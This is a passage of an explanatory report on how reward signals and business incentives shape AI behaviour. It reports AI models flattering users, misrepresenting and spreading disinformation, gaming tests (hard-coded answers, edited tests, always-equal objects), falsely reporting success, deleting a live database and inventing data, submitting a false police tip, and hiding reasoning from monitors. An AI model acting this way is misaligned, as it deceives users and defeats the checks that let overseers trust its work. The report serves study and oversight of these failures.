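chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

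If 60% of raters prefer a flattering reply to a candid one, the flattering reply ends up about 0.41 ahead.

The developer then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the chat model towards replies that score well. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, training that runs to its optimum changes the odds of one reply against another as follows:

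new odds = old odds × e^(score gap ÷ β)

Suppose a model can give only these two replies and starts out equally likely to give either. With β at 1, it ends up flattering 60% of the time, as often as raters prefer it. With β at 0.1, it flatters 98% of the time, so a mild preference among raters can lead to almost constant flattery.

There is good evidence that raters prefer replies that agree with the user. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed human comparisons of replies and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people chose.

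Users of ChatGPT can also press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply. These ratings are easy to collect in large numbers, but they come only from people who choose to give them, usually before they know whether the advice worked. In Pan and colleagues' terms, the scope is too narrow, because the rating covers only the moment it is given, while the consequences of the advice may take months to appear.

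### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of sycophancy in GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gives more detail.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory of earlier chats and newer data. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

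A simple example with invented figures shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. A user asks about a plan to put all their savings into a food truck. The total reward is a weighted average of the main signal and the thumbs signal.

| | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total, thumbs weight 0% | Total, thumbs weight 20% | Total, thumbs weight 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.80 | 0.50 | **0.80** | **0.74** | 0.68 |
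| Flattering reply | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 | **0.72** |

Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight to user approval would together make flattery the better strategy. Each would still pass if tested separately, because the candid reply would score higher with only one change in place.

OpenAI has not published its real weights, and its explanation is tentative. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal mattered. It is also unclear how new the signal was, because the earlier account describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of training, while the later one describes an additional reward based on them.

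Before OpenAI released the update, its standard test results were generally good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers were uneasy about the change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI gave the quantitative results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

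Those numbers were poor evidence on this point because the user trial measured thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, which partly overlapped with what the model had just been trained on. A model that has learned to win approval will probably do well on a test of approval, whether or not its advice has improved.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI found that, besides flattering people, the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive acts. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every chat. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

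The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when metrics looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback, and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

OpenAI's sycophantic update was a case of a misspecified objective, because the company's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, without a court order. It had a strong reason to act quickly because users could see the flattery and mocked it in public. Facebook took three years to stop rewarding the angry emoji, whose effect no single user could see.

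Later models seem to be less sycophantic. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% in tests designed to provoke them. But many users complained about losing GPT-4o, often because they missed its warmth, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

### What sycophancy does to users

OpenAI's accounts don't measure harm to users, but several controlled studies have looked for it. One of the largest, published by Myra Cheng and colleagues in *Science* in 2026, compared advice from 11 models with advice from people and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often. When readers of a Reddit forum had agreed that a post's writer was in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer about half the time.

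The researchers then ran experiments with more than 2,400 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot the researchers had set up to be either affirming or less affirming. According to the 2025 draft, people who talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right, were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, and were 13% more willing to use the chatbot again. Some of the gap may come from the less affirming chatbot persuading people that they were at fault. The study also measured people's intentions rather than their behavior.

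In three experiments with 3,285 people in 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues found that short political conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbot and considered it unbiased, but considered the disagreeing one highly biased. If users can't tell that a chatbot is taking their side, collecting more of their ratings won't correct its sycophancy.

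Flattery can also get in the way of learning. Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths (2026) had 557 people try to work out a hidden rule about numbers with help from an AI. An ordinary language model hindered them about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic, and made them similarly overconfident. People shown random examples that fitted the rule discovered it five times as often.

Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher (2025) trained five models to sound warmer, then tested them on factual and medical questions. The warmer versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals', and they were more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Training the models to sound colder did not have this effect. A developer could therefore make a model less reliable just by training it to sound pleasant.

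Most of these studies used models that are now old, and none followed people for long enough to show whether the effects last. But they all found that people tend to like the version that serves them worse. An extreme case like the GPT-4o update embarrasses its developer, but milder flattery might keep customers coming back, which would give a company less reason to remove it.

### Models trained on simulated audiences

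Companies also use language models to persuade other people, such as customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of training models to succeed with an audience. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three tasks: selling electronics, campaigning for a candidate and posting about a news article.

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 different people, who commented on the messages and picked the one they preferred. The researchers trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict these comments. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked 1,024 new messages per task for deception and other faults.

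The table shows the results of text feedback. "Gain" is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%. A gain of 7.5 points means it won 57.5% of the time.

| Task and fault | Qwen: gain | Qwen: messages with the fault | Llama: gain | Llama: messages with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 points | 0.91% → 1.27% | 5.9 points | 2.28% → 2.60% |
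| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 points | 5.70% → 7.23% | 4.9 points | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 3.0 points | 26.69% → 29.87% | 4.9 points | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 points | 1.66% → 4.79% | 2.4 points | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging harm | 7.5 points | 1.60% → 1.86% | 2.4 points | 0.98% → 1.37% |

The best-known result is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 posts to 49. Llama's disinformation fell by 28.9% on the same task, even though its posts also became more popular. Llama had started at a much higher rate and still produced more disinformation than Qwen after the fall.

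In the sales results too, more misrepresentation didn't always bring many more sales. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its sales gain was only 0.08 points. A seller whose pitches made more false claims without winning more customers would have its own reason to change the training. The increase in misrepresentation is also small enough to be partly noise. When GPT-4o checked the text-feedback pitches three times, one check found misrepresentation in 0.98% of them, the same as one of the checks before training.

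The trade between votes and disinformation was less neat than the abstract suggests, because the two figures it pairs come from different models. Llama, trained with text feedback, gained 4.9% in votes. The 22.3% rise in disinformation came from Qwen, which was trained with the simpler method and gained only 2.4 points.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, income and similar traits instead of by short biographies. The models again became more persuasive. Populist rhetoric rose by 19.3% on average and misrepresentation by 18.0%, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of harm fell by 5.7%. Social media disinformation rose by an average of 9.2%, compared with 71.1% in the experiments that used biographies.

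Human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the simulated result, which is some evidence that the persuasion works on real people. The fault counts have weaker support because people checked only 20 messages for each kind of fault, too few to rule out an error rate of 1% or 2%. An error rate that size would be as large as several of the effects.

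The increases probably occurred because the simulated audience saw only the messages. When a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, which the product description never mentioned, no customer could object. Real customers can return the case and leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that such feedback might reduce the problem.

The study suggests that training a model to please an audience that can't check its claims can increase deception, even when the model is told to stay truthful. Whether it does depends on the model, the task and the audience. The experiment doesn't show that competition always makes models less honest, or that dishonesty made these models more successful.

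### The lawsuits by US states

Several US states allege that sycophancy in ChatGPT is a commercial strategy. The Florida Attorney General (2026) sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. According to ArcaMax, Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with users because longer conversations produce more data and make people more likely to buy a subscription.

Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), prosecutors accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws in a reckless pursuit of profit. The states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent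 attacks (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Iowa alleges ChatGPT has coached people to kill themselves. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends. The states have yet to prove these claims in court.

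OpenAI replied that it has built protections for teenagers that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. It wants rules that cover the whole industry instead of one company. The average is relevant to a claim that ChatGPT hooks most teenagers, but it is weak evidence about the heaviest users, who are probably most at risk.

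Florida cites the GPT-4o update as evidence in its lawsuit against OpenAI. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that the complaint treats sycophancy as a designed feature and quotes OpenAI's admission that the model's replies had become too supportive. The admission shows that OpenAI's training produced sycophancy, but not that OpenAI intended it. The complaint also cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This is weak evidence by itself, because "yes" is the right answer to many questions.

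Internal records could show OpenAI's motive. If staff measured how much sycophancy raised use or subscriptions, and managers kept it for that reason, the damage would be an external harm. If the company kept trying to reduce sycophancy and failed, it would be a specification failure, though the states might still win because a company can break consumer law without meaning to.

### Subscriptions, payment by use and advertising

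Florida's theory depends on how a chat assistant earns money. A subscriber pays the same each month however much they chat, and every extra message adds to the company's computing costs, so the company profits most from customers who renew but don't use the service heavily. It has little reason to prolong conversations for their own sake, but it has a reason to make the assistant likeable, and the experiments suggest that flattery makes people more willing to return. The campaign to bring back GPT-4o shows how strongly some subscribers feel about a model's personality.

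Free users complicate this because they pay nothing until they subscribe. A long, agreeable conversation might persuade them to subscribe, as Florida alleges, or it might only cost the company money.

Providers that charge by use earn more from long replies, but business customers can compare costs and switch providers. A business that uses an assistant to answer its customers may also prefer short, accurate replies, although it could equally ask for a model that flatters customers into buying.

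Advertising gives a company a reason to keep free users chatting, as it does with a social media feed, but it also makes some conversations worth more than others. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that in most ChatGPT campaigns, advertisers now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. Under that system, an hour of agreeable talk about loneliness earns little, while five minutes on choosing a mattress could earn several dollars. The company therefore has a more direct incentive to steer people towards products than to keep them talking.

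ChatGPT's advertising reached $1 billion in annualised revenue by the end of August, which is less than a dollar a year per weekly user and only about 2–3% of OpenAI's estimated total revenue. For now, subscriptions and business customers should have far more influence on how OpenAI trains its models.

### Advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads to some US users on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

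OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) limits advertisements to adults on the free plan and Go, the cheapest paid plan. They carry a label and appear apart from the answer. OpenAI said that during the test it would not show them near topics such as health, mental health or politics, or to anyone it predicted was under 18. People on the free plan can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day. In October the company added larger advertisements with pictures. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows these appearing while ChatGPT generates an image.

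Advertisers compete in a second-price auction, in which the winner normally pays only about enough to beat the runner-up, and relevance counts as well as price. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 for a click. Advertisers pay for clicks on ChatGPT as they do on Facebook, so the failures seen on Facebook could recur. The first study of who sees the advertisements already found one similarity. Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that Emma Lurie and colleagues set up 91 simulated accounts, and that those representing people on lower incomes were more likely to see advertisements.

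OpenAI promises that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system writes the reply and another, with its own models and code, handles the advertisements. The advertising system turns the conversation into search queries to find possible advertisements, and a language model also suggests candidates. The system checks them for relevance, likely engagement and compliance with OpenAI's rules, and an auction sets the winner and the price. Another model writes a neutral introduction for the advertisement.

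This design should prevent the simplest kind of interference, in which an advertiser's bid reaches the model that writes the answer. It would not prevent advertising from gradually influencing which models OpenAI releases. OpenAI chooses between versions of its models partly by looking at how people use them. If it ever counted advertising revenue as a sign of success, it could end up choosing versions that mention products more often, without any advertiser's involvement. OpenAI says it optimises answers only for helpfulness. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* objects that users can't check this because they have no access to the training.

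Google shows advertisements in its AI search results and Microsoft shows them in its assistant, while Anthropic has said that Claude will stay free of them, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

Many language models will favour a sponsor if their operator asks them to. Wu and colleagues gently instructed 23 leading models to favour a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most recommended it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), an attempt to reproduce that result, found that a short user request of about 30 tokens stopped 12 models from making the sponsored recommendations. A model's training therefore won't necessarily protect users from a biased operator, though these experiments aren't evidence that OpenAI gives ChatGPT any such instruction.

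Researchers could test ChatGPT directly by asking the same shopping questions from accounts that see advertisements and accounts that don't, then comparing the products it recommends. This comparison would miss a gradual change that affected every account. To detect one, researchers would need to save ChatGPT's answers every month and check whether it recommends companies more often after they start to advertise.

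## Coding agents rewarded for passing tests

Scoring a chat assistant's replies takes human judgment, or a second model trained to imitate it, but a computer can score a program by running tests on it. Developers can therefore train coding agents on far more attempts than people could rate. But the score covers only what the tests check, and agents have found many ways to pass tests without doing the assigned task.

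### How tests become a reward

A unit test runs one piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. To train an agent, a developer gives it a task, such as fixing a bug, lets it edit files and run commands, and then runs the tests. The reward might be 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails. Reinforcement learning then makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in successful attempts. Running the tests can take only seconds, and many software projects already have them.

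Wang and colleagues note that people often assume these rewards are hard to cheat because the check is objective. But it ignores how the agent reached its result. Suppose a delivery firm wants a function that turns a parcel's weight into a price: £3, plus £2 per kilogram, plus a £5 surcharge from 10 kg upwards. The agent can see three tests, for parcels of 1, 4 and 10 kg. This code passes all of them:

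```
def price(kg):
    if kg == 1: return 5
    if kg == 4: return 11
    if kg == 10: return 28
    return 0
```

The table compares it with two honest attempts, for every whole number of kilograms from 1 to 30.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Correct prices, 1–30 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule exactly | 3 of 3 (100%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Starts the surcharge just above 10 kg | 2 of 3 (67%) | 29 of 30 (97%) |
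| Stores the three answers | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |

The tests give the stored answers a higher score than a program that is almost entirely right. In Pan and colleagues' terms, the proxy's scope is too narrow, because it measures the right thing on too few inputs.

Training can turn occasional cheating into a habit. Suppose 5 of an agent's first 100 attempts at a hard task solve it properly and 10 just store the answers the tests expect. All 15 earn the full reward, so two-thirds of the attempts that training reinforces are cheating. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high reward in a way that defeats the task's purpose.

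### METR's findings in 2025

METR (2025), a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, published records of 103 runs in which agents tried to get round a task's rules without being prompted to. One agent was asked to speed up a program that gives a model extra training, but it skipped the training and submitted a link to the original model. Another was told not to train a model on hand-written answers. It wrote some answers itself and trained the model on them.

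The 103 runs make up about 1% of a collection of 10,919, but METR warns against using the collection to estimate how common the behaviour is. It found the runs by looking for odd scores and telltale words.

On particular tasks the rate can be very high. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's June 2025 results for one experiment with several versions of the instructions. Rogero wrote the overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, but much of it is other groups' measurements.

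| Instruction added to the task | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| To stick to approaches the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| Not to cheat | 80% |
| Not to reward hack | 70% |
| To take no shortcuts, because the result will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

All five rates are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 attempts per instruction. If METR made that many, the gap between 70% and 80% is only two attempts, so none of these instructions clearly helped.

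A threat may work better. In a week-long project published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, a participant repeated one of METR's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model. The model hacked the task in all ten runs, and explicitly telling it to do the training itself made no difference. When the participant added a line saying that cheating would lead to disqualification, the model hacked the task in three of ten runs. Another language model judged which runs were hacks. The participant could not explain why the threat worked.

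### Tasks that only cheating can pass

Someone usually has to read the code to tell a clever solution from a hack. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem with tests that no correct program could pass. The researchers took 103 hard algorithm problems and 349 bug fixes from real software projects, and had a language model alter the tests. In one version of each task, one test requires a wrong answer. In the other, two tests contradict each other, for instance by requiring the same calculation to give both 4 and 5. For the bug fixes, the researchers also confirmed that the known correct solution failed the altered tests.

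Agents were instructed to follow the written specification, and to stop and report any test that conflicted with it, so an agent that passed had gone against its instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the bug-fix tasks that had one wrong test, but only 2.9% of the corresponding algorithm problems.

The agents used four methods. Some edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Some wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer, like the delivery firm's program. Some wrote code that counted how often a test had called it and changed its answer on the second call. Others returned an object programmed to count as equal to whatever the test compared it with. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

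The next table shows how often agents passed tasks with contradictory tests. The strict instructions were to stop if a test was wrong and not to change the code to fit it. In the last column, agents could also end the task by flagging it for a person.

| Tasks | Model | Looser instructions | Strict instructions | Strict, with a way to end the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% | – |
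| Algorithm problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% | – |
| Bug fixes | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% | 9% |
| Bug fixes | o3 | – | 49% | 12% |
| Bug fixes | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% | Much smaller fall |

Strict instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the algorithm problems but had only a modest effect in large projects. Giving the OpenAI models a way to end the task worked much better. Without that option, the software reported each failure and waited for another attempt, even though the model had been instructed to stop. Some of the cheating therefore came from how the researchers ran the agents. A company that deploys agents can change its own setup without retraining a model.

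Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored their performance on ordinary tasks. It also blocked the Claude models' most common trick, but not the other three tricks.

These rates probably overstate cheating in everyday work, where the tests and the specification usually agree. Some passes may also result from misunderstandings. In one case, Opus 4.1 justified its code as a way to keep older settings working, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had misread the task or made up an excuse.

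### Newer models

Reward hacking remained common in tests from 2026. According to Rogero, METR found between February and March that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark. In June, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. METR did not consider Sol's results a reliable measure of the model's abilities.

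The same month, the company behind the coding assistant Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a benchmark of software tasks. The model classified 63% of the successful solutions as found rather than worked out. Finding known answers makes the benchmark score misleading, but it would matter less at work, where a programmer who found a published fix would usually be right to use it.

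These rates come from different tasks, so they don't show a trend since 2025. Studies that compare several models on the same tasks disagree about whether stronger models cheat more. In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cursor also found more cheating by stronger models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. On a third benchmark, SpecBench, stronger models cheated less.

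Greater ability could raise or lower the rate. A stronger model can solve more tasks honestly, so it needs shortcuts less, but it can also find shortcuts that a weaker model would miss. The results would then depend on how hard the tasks are and how well the tests are protected. According to Rogero, a 2026 benchmark supports this explanation, finding that models that don't hack standard tasks may do so on harder versions.

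There is better evidence that the hacks have become more elaborate. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. Recent models can also still ignore instructions. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, an article about METR's research, describes an Anthropic agent that hacked a task after a programmer told it not to cheat. An internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to erase evidence of how it reached its result.

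### The deleted database at Replit

Agents also cheat in ordinary use. Transluce, a research group, examined records of real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review. Rogero reports that Transluce found high rates of both, with severe cases in nearly 2% of sessions. At that rate, a programmer who runs ten sessions a day would encounter about one severe case a week.

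The best-known failure of a deployed coding agent happened in July 2025 at Replit, whose customers build software by describing it to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a company for people in the software business, had told the agent not to change anything, but it deleted his project's live production database. SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site, reports that the agent said it had "panicked" and had ignored an instruction to show every change before making it.

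The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but according to Fortune (2025), he recovered it himself. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public collection of AI incidents, reports that the agent also invented data to cover up its mistake. The entry is partly AI-generated and describes the data loss as permanent, although Lemkin recovered the data.

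The lack of limits on the agent's permissions best explains how the loss was possible. The agent was working on a version still in development, yet it could delete live data, and the only safeguard was a written instruction. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Replit also improved its system for restoring data and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. This was mainly an implementation fault, since a change to the setup would have prevented the loss.

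None of this explains why the agent ran the command. Its statement that it had panicked is poor evidence of the reason, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for an action without access to the cause. A reward for passing tests is an unlikely cause, since deleting a database would rarely help an agent pass them.

Such a reward could more easily explain the invented data, which made the work look better than it was. The false statement about recovery may have been a simple mistake. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes a description of Replit's restore function that covers database changes but mentions only the development environment, so it may not have been obvious that the function would work on a live database.

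### Claude's actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and the company's own use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action: exploiting a basic software flaw on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around restrictions on data, and evading the limits of Claude's web-fetching tool.

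Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact and considers them much less severe than earlier incidents in which Claude gained access to real computer systems during security tests. It notified the agencies and withheld details that might expose their weaknesses.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it submitted an invented tip through the Philadelphia police department's page for tips about an unsolved murder. The police marked the tip as spam and did not investigate it, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

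According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. A technical block on forms would have prevented the false tip, so missing permission controls are part of the explanation. Bad judgment is another part, because a competent assistant shouldn't need a specific rule against inventing evidence in a murder case. The task also contributed, because an agent that has to find something to do on every page it visits can complete its task by filling in whatever form it finds there.

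A misspecified reward is a more plausible explanation for the other three kinds of action. In each, Claude got past an obstacle where it should have stopped, and an agent rewarded only for finished tasks learns to do that. Anthropic had made a similar point in August, writing in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its security tests favour models that persist and work around obstacles. But Anthropic has not shown that training caused the actions in the October report. Weak barriers also contributed, at least where Claude could evade the limits of its own tool.

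Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". That removes the opportunity for harm during those tests, but it doesn't change any tendency to work around restrictions.

### What customers reward

Coding is the largest category of business spending on AI applications, so AI developers have strong reasons to satisfy coding customers, who want finished work. Suppose one agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and reports that it failed the other 20, while another completes the same 80 and reports success on all 100. The second agent looks better at first. A manager who counts reported successes may choose it, and so may a developer who uses that count as a reward.

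The advantage lasts until someone uses the code. Few users are happy with broken code, whereas they often enjoy flattery. The delivery firm would find the fault in its price function when the first 7 kg parcel shipped for free, and might then cancel its subscription. Lemkin publicly asked how anyone could rely on Replit when it ignored orders and deleted a database, and within days the company had announced safeguards.

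Reward hacking in code is therefore mainly a case of a misspecified objective, and developers have commercial reasons to reduce it. Those reasons are weakest where customers are unlikely to notice faults. A customer who can't read code may not discover for months that an agent hard-coded the answers to a few tests, and a fault in a rarely used part of a program might never be found.

Benchmarks also give developers an incentive to let models cheat. Customers compare models partly by their scores, and a model that looks up the answers scores higher. A developer that prevents this may appear to fall behind a competitor that doesn't.

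### What developers have changed

Anthropic's August report describes in unusual detail how the company tried to stop reward hacking in training. Anthropic started building monitoring tools after noticing, only late in training, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to hack its rewards. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic restarted from an earlier version and changed the tasks that had taught these habits.

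By spring, Anthropic was adding training environments faster than it could check them. An environment consists of a task, the software the agent works in, and the rule for scoring the result. In April the company stopped all changes to its environments for about a month, rebuilt its review process, and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking or broken tasks. It put those back into use only after fixing them.

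The repairs were incomplete because some flawed environments went undetected and human reviewers dismissed some correct alarms from the monitors. False alarms may help explain the dismissals. In METR's tests, the best monitors caught 80–90% of reward hacking and deliberate underperformance while wrongly flagging 5% of honest runs. If 2% of 10,000 runs contained a hack, a monitor that caught 85% of the hacks would flag 170 hacked runs and 490 honest ones, so about three in four alarms would be false. Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught only 42–65% of the cheating on large projects.

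To test the effects of hackable training environments, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real ones. The model became strongly motivated to score highly and, in simulations, willing to cause harm for the sake of a task. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. This is good evidence that hackable tasks can cause serious misbehaviour, but it doesn't show how much the April repairs achieved. To measure that, Anthropic would need to compare a model trained on the old mix of tasks with one trained on the repaired mix.

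Evidence from outside the company is mixed. *ImpossibleBench* found lower cheating rates for Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, which would fit an improvement after Sonnet 3.7. But in METR's later test, Opus 4.6 still tried to hack on most attempts.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can often spot a planned hack there. But Rogero cites OpenAI research in which models that were penalised for such reasoning during training learned to hide their intentions and kept hacking. Developers can avoid this by using the reasoning to find faulty tasks but not to calculate the reward. Anthropic tries to keep its models' reasoning out of their training for this reason, but found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally included it.

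In another method, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that it may exploit the tests. A model that does so is following instructions, so training is less likely to teach it that breaking rules is rewarded. The method can also help developers find tests that need repair. Rogero reports that it worked better than training on human feedback, which removed the resulting misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Researchers understand little about why inoculation prompting works, and they have found gaps in it.

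Better tests are the most direct remedy, but they become harder to write as agents take on larger jobs. Testing three more parcel weights would expose the stored prices in the delivery firm's function. For a program with hundreds of thousands of lines, writing tests that cover everything the customer cares about could take longer than having an agent write the program.

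## Comparing the cases with incident records

The seven cases differ in who paid, what the system was rewarded for and who was harmed. The years of wide use in the table are approximate.

| Case | Who pays | What the system or its owner counts | Type of failure | Who was harmed | Wide use | Failure documented | Corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook advertisement delivery | Advertisers | Clicks | Mainly external harm | People not shown jobs or homes; fraud victims | Early 2010s | 2019 | Housing in 2023, after a lawsuit; the rest in part |
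| Engagement ranking | Advertisers, indirectly | Predicted reactions | Misspecified objective and external harm | Users and political debate | Early 2010s | 2018 inside Facebook, 2021 in public | Angry emoji in 2020; the method remains |
| Automated selling in 2010 | A fund company | Recent trading volume | Misspecified objective | The fund company and small investors | 2000s | 2010 | New trading pauses within weeks |
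| Pricing software | Sellers and landlords | Profit | External harm | Customers and tenants | Late 2010s | 2020 | No, apart from limits on RealPage's data |
| Police face searches | Taxpayers | Possible matches and arrests | External harm, partly misspecified | People wrongly matched | 2010s | 2019 | New rules in Detroit in 2024; Britain reversed a stricter threshold |
| Chat assistants | Subscribers and businesses | User approval | Misspecified objective | Users | 2023 | 2023 | One update within days; milder flattery in part |
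| Coding agents | Software companies | Passed tests | Misspecified objective | Customers | 2025 | 2025 | In part |

The gap between wide use and a documented failure shrank from several years for advertising to almost nothing for coding agents, partly because outsiders can test the newer systems more easily. Anyone can question a chat assistant or give a coding agent a rigged test, whereas Ali and colleagues had to buy advertisements to learn who saw them. The table also exaggerates the trend, because a coding failure that takes ten years to document can't appear in it yet.

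### How quickly deployers correct failures

OpenAI and Replit responded within days to failures that embarrassed them in front of their customers. Meta evened out the delivery of housing advertisements only after almost four years and a lawsuit, and it decided against verifying every advertiser, a step that would have cost it revenue. These cases suggest that deployers quickly correct failures that lose them money or customers and leave profitable failures in place.

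The labels in the table can't be used to test this idea, because it is partly built into them. If the deployer knew about a harm and did nothing, that counts as a sign that the harm is external, so external harms are bound to look persistent. A fair test has to start from what the failure cost the deployer.

Taiwan comes closest to such a test, because the threatened fines changed there while the company and its software stayed the same. Meta verified advertisers in Taiwan once those fines exceeded its local profit.

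Several cases fit badly:

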